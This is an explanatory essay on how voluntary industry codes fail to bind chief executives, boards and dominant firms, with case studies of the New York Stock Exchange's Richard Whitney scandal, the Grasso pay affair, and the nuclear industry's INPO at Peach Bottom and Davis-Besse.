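# Who Voluntary Industry Codes Bind and Who They Leave Out

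## What an industry code covers and how its limits are drawn

A voluntary code is a set of rules of conduct that firms adopt, alone or together, without being legally required to. Stock exchanges, clothing brands and newspapers have written such codes, as have developers of artificial intelligence since 2023. Codes can leave out firms that never agree to them, people inside participating firms whom the wording doesn't cover, and decisions excluded by narrow definitions. A coverage gap is a person, firm or decision that matters to a code's purpose but that the code does not bind. The most consequential gaps tend to involve chief executives, boards of directors, controlling owners and the biggest companies, since their decisions affect the most people.

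### Codes, pledges and laws

Industry Canada's *Voluntary Codes* (1998), a government leaflet, defines voluntary codes as commitments, not required by legislation, that companies, associations and other organisations make "to influence or control behaviour". The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) defines a code of conduct more narrowly, as "an agreement or set of rules not imposed by law" that sets out the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound by it.

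A voluntary code differs from law mainly in that it applies only to firms that accept it, and those firms can usually withdraw. A statute on heater safety, by contrast, applies to every heater maker in the country. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) tells businesses that industry-led codes apply only to members that sign up and that it does not enforce them.

The word "code" can refer to very different documents. Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, found Australians using it for everything from an association's unenforced statement of ideals to rules with the full force of legislation. Codes also differ in who writes them and how they are enforced. The simplest kind is a policy that one company writes for itself and can change whenever it likes. In a joint pledge, several companies publicly agree to one text,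 and each is called a signatory. Pledges often come with no staff and no penalties. Trade associations go further when they set up a self-regulatory body, an organisation that an industry creates and usually pays for, and that applies the industry's own rules.

Governments can also back a code, which Terry and Australian officials call co-regulation. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes a range of such links. In the United States, the National Advertising Division, an industry programme, can refer advertisers that ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, a government agency. Some governments make membership of a financial services scheme a condition of an operating licence, which makes the code largely compulsory. The OECD drew on 23 schemes, most of which nobody had independently evaluated, and left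 out areas where self-regulation had not worked, so its evidence is skewed towards successful schemes.

### Who holds power inside a company

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets out who is in charge of them. A board of directors manages the company's business or oversees those who do. The board appoints and removes the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director, with or without a reason.

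A controlling owner is a person with enough votes to replace the board, which is supposed to supervise the chief executive. Delaware's statute counts anyone with a majority of the voting power or the right to choose a majority of the board. It also counts someone with at least a third of the votes who has managerial authority and, in practice, the same power as a majority holder. The listing rules of the New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE (2003), use a simpler test: a controlled company is one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power. A chief executive who is also the controlling owner can dismiss the directors who have the power to remove her as chief executive.

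Boards hand sensitive matters to committees. A committee is independent if its members do not work for the company and have no other material tie to it. Under the 2003 rules, most listed companies need a majority of independent directors and wholly independent committees to nominate directors and set the chief executive's pay. Controlled companies are exempt from these requirements, but they still need an independent audit committee, as Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* notes, and a code of conduct.

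### Six questions that fix a code's coverage

The ACCC advises industries to settle "who and what the code will cover" before they start writing, along with oversight and penalties. Six questions between them fix a code's real reach:

1. Which firms have signed?
2. Which people inside those firms does the code bind?
3. Which decisions and products count?
4. Who may grant exceptions?
5. Who may rewrite the text?
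6. Who can punish whom?

A code's scope clause states which firms, people, products or decisions the code applies to, though it usually specifies only the firms, people and products. The powers to excuse firms, rewrite the code and punish breaches are often set out in other documents, such as an association's constitution or a committee's terms of reference, so someone who reads only the code will not see them.

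Brindle Heaters, an invented company, makes portable electric heaters. It belongs to the Heater Makers' Association, also invented, whose code requires a safety test before any product ships. Brindle has copied this rule into its staff handbook. A cold winter is coming, and a rival has released a new model. Brindle's chief executive, Joan Oakes, wants her new heater in the shops before anyone has tested it.

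Oakes's easiest way out is to leave. Brindle joined by choice, so unless the membership contract has a notice period, she can resign on Monday and ship on Tuesday, though she would still have the handbook to deal with. The rival may never have joined. The OECD lists such free-riders among the usual problems of self-regulation. They avoid the cost of complying but benefit as much as anyone if the code persuades the government not to legislate. Staying out gives less protection than it seems to, at least in Canada, where the legal study *Voluntary Approaches, the Environment and the Law* found that failure to follow a code can weigh heavily against a company that never consented to it.

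Suppose Brindle stays in. The handbook's rule covers "employees". Oakes probably is one, since she has an employment contract, but outside directors are not, and neither is an owner who holds no post. If the board votes to ship the heater, the warehouse manager who loads the lorry may be the only person in breach. American rules for listed companies close part of this gap. The NYSE requires a code that covers directors, officers and employees. Federal securities law is looser. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Code of ethics* rule requires a public company to disclose whether it has a code that applies to its chief executive and, if not, explain why. Neither rule mentions owners as such.

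Oakes could also exploit the code's wording. She could call the first 5,000 heaters a customer trial and argue that nothing has "shipped". She could describe the new model as a variant of one that passed last year, or order a test that lasts ten minutes. Or she could put the heaters in Brindle's own offices, where staff would sit beside them all winter but no customer would see them. This last case resembles internal deployment in AI, where a developer's own staff and systems use a model before, or without, its public release.

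If the wording is tight, Oakes can ask for a waiver, which is formal permission for a named person or act to depart from a code. If Brindle's head of safety can grant waivers, Oakes will be asking someone whose salary she sets. Many listed companies divide the power to grant waivers by the rank of the person who needs one. *Transparency & Authenticity*, part of the insurance firm Ryan Specialty's code, lets the chief compliance officer waive violations by ordinary staff, but only the board or its audit committee may do so for directors and executive officers. The NYSE requires this restriction for directors and executive officers in every listed company's code. It also requires prompt disclosure to shareholders, on the theory that publicity will discourage casual waivers.

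Disclosure of waivers has a poor record. In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Rodrigues and Stegemoller studied the rule Congress passed after Enron's collapse, which requires companies to disclose when they waive their ethics codes for their most senior executives. Among 200 randomly chosen companies, they found one disclosed waiver in five years. In the same companies' other filings, they found 33 instances in which a company appeared to have broken the rule, and another 70 in which it had nothing to disclose because it had weakened its code until it no longer forbade the conflict of interest.

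Those 70 instances show why the power to rewrite a rule matters as much as the power to waive it. Oakes needs no waiver if she can change "safety test" to "safety review" in the handbook. A public company in the United States has to disclose some amendments, including changes to ethics provisions that apply to its top officers, but that requirement could well not cover a vaguer rule on product testing. The association's code is harder for her to change because other members have a say. European law defines a code owner as whoever formulates and revises a code or monitors compliance with it. A single trader can be a code owner, as Brindle is for its handbook.

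Finally, it matters who can punish whom. Oakes can sack an engineer who skips a test, but only the board can sack Oakes, and it will hesitate to try if Oakes holds 60% of the votes. The association can reprimand or expel Brindle, which hurts the company but leaves its chief executive in her job. The NYSE also acknowledged in its own rules that suspending or delisting a company can harm the shareholders those rules are meant to protect, so it gave itself a milder option, a letter of public reprimand.

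One weak provision in a code is enough to leave Oakes unbound. Even if the code names the chief executive, defines shipping broadly and forbids all waivers, it doesn't bind her if she can edit it on her own.

### Reasons offered for gaps at the top

Some proposed explanations concern power. The people at the top write or approve the code, and few people draft rules against themselves. The OECD makes a similar point about whole industries. An industry may have to water down a scheme to win enough support, and the scheme may favour a few companies if they dominate its governance. A related claim is that enforcers answer to the people they would have to punish. Inside a firm, the compliance chief reports to the firm's leaders. Across an industry, members fund the self-regulatory body, which can grow too close to them, a risk the OECD calls regulatory capture. The New York Stock Exchange under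 Richard Whitney in the 1930s is a hard test of that claim.

Large firms can also stay outside a code. The Government of Canada has advised that codes work best in industries with comparatively few players of similar size and market power, where there are also sanctions and a credible threat of legal action. If that is right, codes are poorly suited to an industry with one dominant firm. That firm's participation matters most, but it loses little by refusing to join, and the code then covers only its smaller competitors.

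Other explanations are legal, and company lawyers put most weight on directors' discretion. A board owes the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a duty to act for their benefit and not its own, and on this view it cannot sign away its judgement in advance. The leading authority is a 1998 Delaware Supreme Court decision on a takeover fight over Quickturn, a technology company. Quickturn's directors had adopted a measure that would have stopped a newly elected board, for six months, from dropping the company's defences to sell to the bidder who had backed its election. The court struck the measure down on the basis of two rules, set out in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. Any limit on a board's authority must appear in the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter), and a contract that requires directors to act in a way that limits their fiduciary duties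 is "invalid and unenforceable".

Later events have weakened the argument. In 2024 a lower Delaware court relied on the same part of the statute to strike down terms of an agreement that gave the founder and controlling stockholder of the financial firm Moelis & Company rights over matters reserved for the board. The state's legislature responded with a new provision that, as quoted in an opinion from the Delaware Courts, lets a company promise by contract not to take specified actions, or to obtain someone's consent before taking them. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that it did so because the plaintiff sued too late, nine years after the parties entered into the agreement. The court did not decide whether the agreement was lawful,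 but it observed that the company could lawfully have put the disputed terms in its charter. A company therefore has ways to restrict its board, but it is less clear whether a pledge to a trade association would be one of them, since legislators wrote the new provision with stockholder agreements in mind.

Fear of liability gives drafters a reason to be vague. Under the European directive, breaking a code counts as misleading consumers only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, the company has advertised that it is bound, and the breach is likely to affect the average buyer's decision. "We test every heater" meets the first condition, but a cautious lawyer will prefer "We aspire to the highest standards of safety," which does not. Drafters also have some reason to be specific, because the Canadian legal study also found that a company can use its compliance with a code to show due diligence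 in a negligence case.

Finally, competition law limits what rivals may do to each other. If the heater makers agreed that nobody would supply parts to Brindle until it tested its products, they might be enforcing safety or shutting out a competitor, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. The Government of Canada warned that firms can use a code as cover for collusion. In Australia, however, an industry can apply to the ACCC for authorisation of rules that might reduce competition. Competition law can help explain why penalties between firms are weak, but not why Brindle's board might fail to discipline its chief executive.

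These explanations lead to different expectations. If self-interested drafting is the main cause, codes written under outside pressure should bind more senior people than codes written without it. If directors' legal discretion actually prevents codes from binding them, no voluntary code should hold a board or chief executive to account. The nuclear plant operators' programme after the Three Mile Island accident is the natural place to look for a counterexample.

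### The case for leaving the top to ordinary law

Many company lawyers would not call most of this a problem, because someone has to make the final decision. If a safety committee can overrule Brindle's board, it takes over the board's role on safety, and someone then has to supervise the committee. Rules written in advance also miss things. Suppose a hospital's heating fails during a hard frost and Brindle's untested heaters are the only ones within a day's drive. Sending them may be the right decision, and a code that gave nobody the power to make it would be worse. On this view, it is better to leave the decision to people whom everybody can identify and shareholders can remove. Delaware's judges have taken this position even for companies with a dominant owner. The lower court's 2024 opinion in the Moelis case, published by the Delaware Courts, quotes the principle that "director primacy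 remains the centerpiece of Delaware law" when a controlling stockholder is present.

Those directors already have legal duties, which *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, describes. A duty of loyalty forbids them to use their position for personal gain or to have the company break the law for profit. They must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the law, and monitor whether senior managers follow them. A duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce these duties with powers that no trade association has. Adding a voluntary code might only create paperwork, or a second standard that conflicts with the first.

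Ordinary law deliberately leaves directors a good deal of room. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors took in good faith and with due care, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest. A company's charter may also free directors from paying damages for carelessness. The State of Delaware defends this by arguing that sensible shareholders want directors to take honest risks without fear of a lawsuit. Controlling owners have some room as well. The guide describes a searching review of whether their major dealings with the company are fair, but the statute's current text shields many such deals once a committee of disinterested directors or the other shareholders have properly approved them.

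If no statute requires Brindle to run a safety test, and an informed board with no personal stake votes to ship without one, company law offers little basis for challenging the decision. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so a family whose curtains catch fire would have to sue the company afterwards. Defenders of this arrangement can answer that a legislature should fix the problem with a heater safety statute, and that a club of heater makers is the wrong body to write the rules. Their position also implies that when a chief executive, board or owner breaks an industry's standards, the courts, regulators or the company's own directors will step in about as quickly and firmly as the enforcers of a code that covered those leaders would have.

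## The New York Stock Exchange and Richard Whitney, 1930–1938

In the early 1930s the New York Stock Exchange was a private association of 1,375 members, each of whom owned a "seat" that entitled him to trade there. Its governors could suspend or expel any member they found guilty of conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade", and TIME magazine reported that nobody could appeal. Richard Whitney was the exchange's president from 1930 to 1935. He first took a client's securities in 1926 and did so regularly from 1930.

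### Who governed and whom they checked

A Governing Committee made the Exchange's policy. The historian Traflet argues in *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* that this committee, rather than the president, held the real power. Each spring a nominating committee posted a list of candidates for governor, and TIME noted that they almost always won. By the mid-1930s, according to the SEC Historical Society, floor traders and specialists, who handled particular stocks on the trading floor, owned half the seats but held two-thirds of the places on the Governing Committee. This left brokers who served the public with little say. Partners in member firms who owned no seat had no vote.

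The Exchange's main check on its members' finances dated from 1922. Its constitution, which the handbook *The work of the Stock Exchange* quotes, required a financial statement at least twice a year from members "who carry margin accounts for customers". In a margin account, the client borrows from the broker to buy shares and leaves the shares as security. Members sent the form, which Wall Street called the questionnaire, to the Committee on Business Conduct. Firms without margin accounts only had to report, once a year and on demand, which clients' securities they held for safekeeping.

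The New York Stock Exchange's main check on member firms was a full questionnaire, which it did not require from Richard Whitney & Company until early 1938. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that Congress created in 1934 to oversee the securities markets, reported on the case. A September 1938 draft of the SEC (1938) report notes that the Exchange had used the full questionnaire only for firms with margin accounts, and that the first one it required from Whitney's firm produced the clues that exposed him. TIME's *Ex-Knight*, written days after the collapse, explains that the firm was exempt because it dealt with brokers and banks.

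The exemption therefore applied to a type of business, and an obscure bond house would have had it too. Presumably the drafters considered margin lending the dangerous part of broking. But Whitney's firm also held securities for clients, among them the New York Yacht Club, and a broker can pledge those for his own loans whether or not he lends on margin. The annual safekeeping report might have exposed such pledges if anybody had checked it, but the SEC found that the Exchange's auditors normally did not verify safekeeping certificates.

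Traflet argues that Whitney escaped detection because he sat on the Governing Committee and on the Committee on Business Conduct, which received the questionnaires. The scope clause is enough to explain why his firm received no questionnaire for so long. His position may also explain why his colleagues never used their power to demand a safekeeping report from him, though that is harder to prove.

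### Loans, theft and silence

Whitney invested in speculative companies, including a Florida humus business and Distilled Liquors Corporation, on which he lost about $1.6 million, according to TIME. He covered the losses by borrowing. The SEC's draft lists $6,172,800 in special loans from 16 members, member firms or their partners. Nobody had to report such loans to the Exchange, so each lender had little way to find out about the others. Some of the lenders were firms whose partners held office at the Exchange and might have to judge Whitney, and disciplining him could have put their own firms' money at risk.

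Loans weren't enough, so Whitney also raised money for himself by pledging clients' securities and property of the Exchange's Gratuity Fund, a benefit fund for which he acted as broker. His firm was insolvent for at least three and a half years before it failed.

In November 1937, after a clerk noticed irregularities, the fund demanded its property back. Whitney couldn't return it. His brother George, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan & Company, borrowed $1,082,000 from another Morgan partner, Thomas Lamont, and passed it on so that Richard could restore the fund's property. TIME reported that George testified he had told Lamont his brother was "in a jam". Edward Simmons, a governor who had pressed for the return of the securities, knew that Whitney had used the fund's cash as well. According to TIME, he told the SEC he hadn't thought this worth reporting because brokers generally used customers'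 cash. The SEC found that brokers did commonly mix clients' cash with their own and spend it as the business required.

None of these men reported Whitney for misconduct, and he went on trading for more than three months. The SEC blamed an "unwritten code of silence" among members in its conclusions, which TIME's *Code of Silence* excerpts. Lamont testified that he considered his silence entirely proper, and J. P. Morgan said he wouldn't have reported Whitney even if he had known. Morgan's firm replied to the SEC that nothing had been concealed from the Exchange, since the Exchange's own vice president had demanded the property and received it. That is a partly fair defence of Lamont, but it makes the Exchange look worse, because one of its senior officers had enough information in November to start an inquiry and didn't.

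### The collapse

Late in 1937 the Exchange extended its financial questionnaire to firms like Whitney's, apparently to get ahead of the SEC. The form was due on 15 February 1938. Whitney asked for more time, which made the Exchange curious, and when his answers arrived it sent an accountant to check them. According to TIME, a rumour that the firm was dumping Greyhound stock also prompted an investigation, which found that the rumour was false but the firm was insolvent.

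Traflet recounts that Whitney offered to sell his seat if the Exchange dropped the charges, arguing that "I mean the Stock Exchange to millions of people." The Exchange's president, Charles Gay, refused. On 7 March the Governing Committee voted to bring charges, and Gay travelled to Washington that day to tell the SEC. The SEC's *Report on Investigation* (1938) gives the rest of the chronology. On 8 March Gay announced from the rostrum that Whitney's firm was suspended, and on 17 March the Exchange expelled Whitney and suspended two of his partners for three years. Whitney pleaded guilty to two charges of grand larceny, and on 11 April a court sentenced him to five to ten years in Sing Sing prison.

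Whitney's case counts against the view that a body like the Exchange will never punish its own leaders. The governors charged him, a former president who was still a governor, within three weeks of the due date on his form. But by then he was bankrupt and could neither help nor harm them. Lamont's case, which reached the governors nine months later, was harder.

### A reorganisation under threat

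Whitney insisted for years that the Exchange needed no outside supervision, and he told staff of a Senate investigation into Wall Street that it was "a perfect institution". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left exchanges to govern themselves, but the SEC could change some of their rules if they failed to act. William Douglas, who became the SEC's chairman in 1937, described this power as a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

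After stock prices fell sharply that autumn, Douglas threatened to take over the Exchange. The SEC's October memorandum, *Problems of Organization and Administration of the New York Stock Exchange* (1937), set out his proposals for a smaller Governing Committee, votes for all partners, expert staff, and a salaried president who had never belonged to the Exchange or to a member firm. Gay appointed a committee under Carle Conway, chairman of the manufacturer Continental Can, and in January 1938 it recommended similar changes. The governors approved them with no votes against and Whitney abstaining.

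The plan was written and formally accepted because of the threat of direct regulation, before anyone outside a small circle knew about the thefts. It is less clear that it would have been carried out. Traflet believes that the Old Guard, as she calls the old leadership, meant to put it off indefinitely, and the SEC Historical Society describes talks in February so bitter that Douglas asked the Exchange's lawyer where it kept the paper and pencils. Whitney's exposure ended the resistance, and members voted overwhelmingly for a new constitution within days of his expulsion. Even then, Douglas complained in a public statement (SEC 1938) that a nominating committee elected under the old system would choose the candidates for the first new board.

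The Exchange had its new government by June. William McChesney Martin, a young reformer on the Conway committee, became its first paid president. He was a broker, so the SEC didn't get the complete outsider it had asked for. The new Board of Governors included three representatives of the public.

The financial checks changed more. The Exchange's new programme, agreed with the SEC that autumn, closed the gap that had sheltered Whitney's firm:

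| | Before the Whitney case | Under the 1938 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | Firms with margin accounts | All member firms, and every member doing general business with the public |
| Audits | Safekeeping securities normally unverified | Yearly independent audits of firms dealing with the public, and surprise visits |
| Large unsecured loans between members | No duty to report | Borrower and lender both report |
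| Unsecured loans to or from governors | Permitted | Prohibited without a committee's written approval |

The SEC's September draft banned unsecured loans to and from governors without exception. The programme in the published report let "the appropriate committee" approve such loans in advance, in effect allowing it to waive the ban.

### Lamont's case before the new board

On 1 November 1938 the SEC (1938) sent the Exchange its evidence about the people who had known of Whitney's misconduct. It cited the rule against acts "detrimental to the interest or welfare of the Exchange" and left the decision to the new board.

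On 14 December the board voted to do nothing. Martin and Paul Shields, a governor, explained the vote to Douglas two days later, and the SEC's *Memorandum of Conference* (1938) records their account. They said that about ten of the 29 governors present saw no guilt and thought the Exchange would have been better off if the matter had been successfully hushed up. Most of the rest thought there probably was guilt, but that the SEC's hearings had been punishment enough. Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago and a governor for the public, was the only dissenter and wanted suspensions.

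Shields blamed the wording. The governors read "just and equitable principles of trade" as covering only actual buying and selling, and not silence about a colleague's insolvency. Martin disagreed, saying that no wording would have led the board to apply the rules to these particular people. Douglas guessed that the board would have acted vigorously against himself, Shields or Martin. Shields and Martin agreed, and Shields said he had no doubt that it would have punished him in Lamont's place. They hoped that the SEC could find a way to act directly in such cases.

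Shields offered a better argument for the board, which was that it had only the SEC's transcript to go on, and the transcript didn't prove guilt on its face because influential witnesses had excellent lawyers and everyone had denied guilty knowledge. But the board could have held its own hearing. It decided against one because it expected to exonerate the people the SEC had accused.

The memorandum is unusually good evidence because it is a private record of two officials conceding a point against their own institution. It is also evidence that the 1938 reforms had limits. They put firms like Whitney's under inspection and brought in public governors, but the reformed board still declined to discipline a Morgan partner under a rule that covered its members.

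### Silver v. New York Stock Exchange

The Exchange could be much firmer with outsiders. Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, wasn't a member, but he relied on private telephone wires to member firms. In 1959 the Exchange ordered those firms to disconnect him, gave him no hearing and refused to tell him why. Silver sued under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, and in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour.

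Justice Arthur Goldberg's majority opinion began with the ordinary rule that competitors who jointly cut off a rival break the Sherman Act unless they have a justification. The Exchange argued that the 1934 act required it to police its members' dealings, including those with non-members. The Court accepted that this duty could excuse some exclusions, but only as far as necessary to make the 1934 act work. Cutting someone off without notice, reasons or a hearing did not serve that purpose. It also made abuse harder to detect, and the SEC then had no power to review the Exchange's individual decisions.

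Silver's case therefore left industry bodies room to punish, provided that a statute gave them a regulatory role and they followed a fair procedure. Most voluntary codes have no such statute behind them. In 1985 the Court considered a case without one, in which a stationery-buying cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that the lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was legal, and that the expulsion was not automatically illegal. Its legality depended on the likely effect on competition, and so partly on whether the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed. By that reasoning, the heater makers could probably expel Brindle from their association, but an agreement to deny it parts would be far riskier.

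In the year of the ruling, the SEC completed a large study of the securities markets. Its chapter on self-regulation, *The Regulatory Pattern* (SEC, 1963), argued, much as the Court did, that self-regulation works by excluding people, so public officials have to check that private regulators use that power for its proper purpose. The study's findings about the Exchange resembled those of 1938. According to a digest the SEC (1963) issued in August, discipline had been less forceful than circumstances warranted, and firms dealing with the public needed a larger share of the votes.

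### Richard Grasso's pay and the separation of regulation

In August 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Exchange's board approved the rules on independent directors and pay committees that it later imposed on listed companies. The Exchange wasn't a listed company, so the rules didn't apply to it. A year later, while the SEC was still considering them, the Exchange disclosed that it was paying its chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso, $139.5 million in accumulated savings and benefits. It soon emerged that he was due a further $48 million, which he gave up.

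Grasso's pay caused trouble partly because of its size, but also because he ran the body that supervised Wall Street's brokerage firms, and the directors who approved his pay included heads of those firms. In the 1930s the money had gone the other way, when officials lent to Whitney, a man they might have to judge. The SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, demanded an explanation, and managers of large public pension funds called for Grasso to resign. He did so on 17 September 2003, after a majority of the board asked him to.

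An inquiry that the Exchange commissioned judged Grasso's pay excessive by well over $100 million. New York's attorney general sued under the state's law on non-profit corporations, which governed the Exchange at the time, and in 2006 a trial judge ordered Grasso to repay much of the money. Appeal courts threw out the state's claims in 2008, four years after the suit began, and Grasso kept the money, although publicity about his pay had forced him out within weeks.

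The Exchange then separated its regulators from its business side. Under a new constitution in late 2003, a small board independent of the brokerage firms took charge, and the chief regulatory officer reported to that board instead of the chief executive. When the Exchange became part of a publicly traded company in 2006, it moved regulation into a separate non-profit subsidiary. In 2007 the subsidiary's supervision of member firms merged with that of the National Association of Securities Dealers, the self-regulatory body for brokers, to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The industry still pays for FINRA, but the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join it, and the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

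## Nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island: a code that reaches chief executives

American nuclear utilities set up a body with more influence over chief executives than FINRA has, and no statute required them to. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1988 INPO's president told the directors of a large utility that their senior managers were to blame for a failing plant. The utility's chief executive and its president both left office that year.

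### How INPO works

INPO writes standards for running nuclear plants, inspects the plants against them and passes lessons from one operator to the others. The utilities pay for it. About 300 people work there, about 60 of them on loan from the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO lists 22 members, and every organisation with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously.

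INPO's governance looks weak on paper because its president works for the people whose plants INPO inspects. According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The members elect the board each year, and the board elects INPO's president.

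An inspection team, which includes staff from other utilities, watches operators and maintenance crews at work and notes each lapse. INPO's standards also cover managers, and its teams visit head offices. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and returns early if the rating is poor.

The public doesn't see the ratings, but other chief executives do. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president, Zack Pate, showed the chief executives the latest ratings, utility by utility. An executive with a poorly rated plant had to sit among people who had reason to be angry with him, because the industry believed that an accident at any one plant could ruin the rest. The book's title refers to that belief.

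Insurers also use INPO's work. As a condition of cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own, required one of them, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers still consult INPO's best practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The blogger Devanney argues that membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

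### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

Philadelphia Electric ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. J. Lee Everett was its chairman and chief executive, as his open letter in the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* shows. The fullest account of what INPO told him is a letter that Pate wrote to a committee of the company's directors on 11 January 1988. Pate marked it private and confidential, but it became public because Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC. Pate was making a case against the company's leaders, but he attached letters and inspectors' notes from the time, and Austin did not dispute the chronology.

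In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found the plant getting worse and told Everett and Austin so in person. Supervisors were unwilling to enforce standards, and plant managers suspected that head office would overrule them if they tried. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant its lowest rating. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, says that evaluation found 431 shortfalls. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", and sent a second letter because the company's managers had been so defensive at the exit meeting. In April 1986 he met Everett and Austin privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction.

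Little changed, although the NRC was pressing Everett too. In October 1986 INPO inspected again, saw some improvement and raised the plant's rating to 4. On 31 March 1987, less than five months after the exit meeting, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift, which INPO had not discovered. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's management without result, then went to the NRC.

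The company's own inquiry collected worse stories. Interviewees alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that licensed operators held rubber-band and paper-ball fights there. The company let INPO read the interviews only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

The company removed the plant manager, shift superintendents and operators from their jobs, and in September 1987 it told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant. The chief operating officer assured Pate that an outside consultant had reached the same conclusion. The next day the head of the consulting firm told Pate that the problems had started in the corporate organisation, and that he had told the company's leaders so weeks earlier.

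Pate had already bypassed Everett and gone to the board. On 28 August, at the request of the board's nuclear oversight committee, he told directors that the company's approach to managing its reactors had not changed and probably would not. INPO inspected the plant in September and put it back in the lowest category. When inspectors presented further findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

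In his January letter, Pate wrote that management had had ample warning and that a habit of playing down problems had spread from the top. Workers at the plant had lost their jobs, but "no one in the corporate organization appears to have been held accountable." He urged the directors to bring in several senior people from outside and to hold someone responsible. He supplied a copy for each director and asked Everett to give the letter to NEIL, the other utilities that owned shares of Peach Bottom, and the NRC's chairman.

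Austin told the NRC on 29 January that he, Everett and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility. He also thought the letter raised no new substantive issues. He and Everett both left office in 1988. When the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) wrote to the company that August for records of its meetings with the NRC, it addressed the request to a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette.

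INPO was not solely responsible for the change in leadership. It had warned Everett in private for more than two years with little result, and the NRC stopped the reactors. By January 1988 they had produced no power for nine months, and the commissioners had publicly rejected the company's explanation. The board might have replaced its leaders without hearing from Pate. But INPO, not the NRC, pressed the directors to hold executives to account. In July 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) called for action against the company and the individuals who had staffed the shifts.

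Pate could not dismiss anyone, but he gave the facts to people with power over Everett. The directors could replace him, the insurer could reconsider its cover, and the NRC could keep the plant closed. Pate did not ask the directors to give up any of their legal authority, so the arrangement avoids the objection that a board cannot sign away its judgement. Thomas Lamont and the other men who knew about Richard Whitney, by contrast, kept quiet. INPO's reach stopped at the boardroom, however. Nobody in this arrangement could punish the directors for leaving Everett in charge through two years of warnings.

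### Secrecy and the hole at Davis-Besse

In January 1986, people who lived near Peach Bottom had no official way to learn that INPO had put the plant in its lowest category. Secrecy probably helps the inspectors, since managers will admit more if nothing they say can reach a newspaper. It also means that outsiders can rarely check whether INPO's judgements are sound. They got one chance in the 1990s, when a report by the consumer group Public Citizen contrasted INPO evaluations with the government's. The NRC replied in 1994 that the apparent inconsistencies came from differences in scope and detail, and that its overall view of one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, substantially agreed with INPO's.

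Davis-Besse later became the most serious test of both bodies. Reactors like this one use boric acid dissolved in the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, and if the water leaks, the acid can eat through carbon steel. In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, was repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped over. Underneath, workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the full 6.63 inches of steel. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressurised water. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, called the incident the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

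The task force concluded that the event was preventable. Plants had been reporting corrosion from such leaks for more than 30 years, and Davis-Besse had already had at least two cases. The task force blamed the plant, the NRC and the industry for failing to follow up on that experience. INPO's central job is to pass on experience, so it bears some of the blame. The NRC did no better. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum 2016) points out that on one day in April 2002 the NRC announced both that it rated Davis-Besse among the country's best plants and that corrosion there had badly eroded safety margins.

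Peer inspection is a poor defence against errors that the whole industry makes. Inspectors at Peach Bottom could see slackness because they came from better-run plants, but at Davis-Besse the rest of the industry had made the same mistake as the plant. In 1993 groups of reactor owners had concluded that staff on routine inspections would spot any acid damage to the lid long before it became dangerous, and the NRC had agreed.

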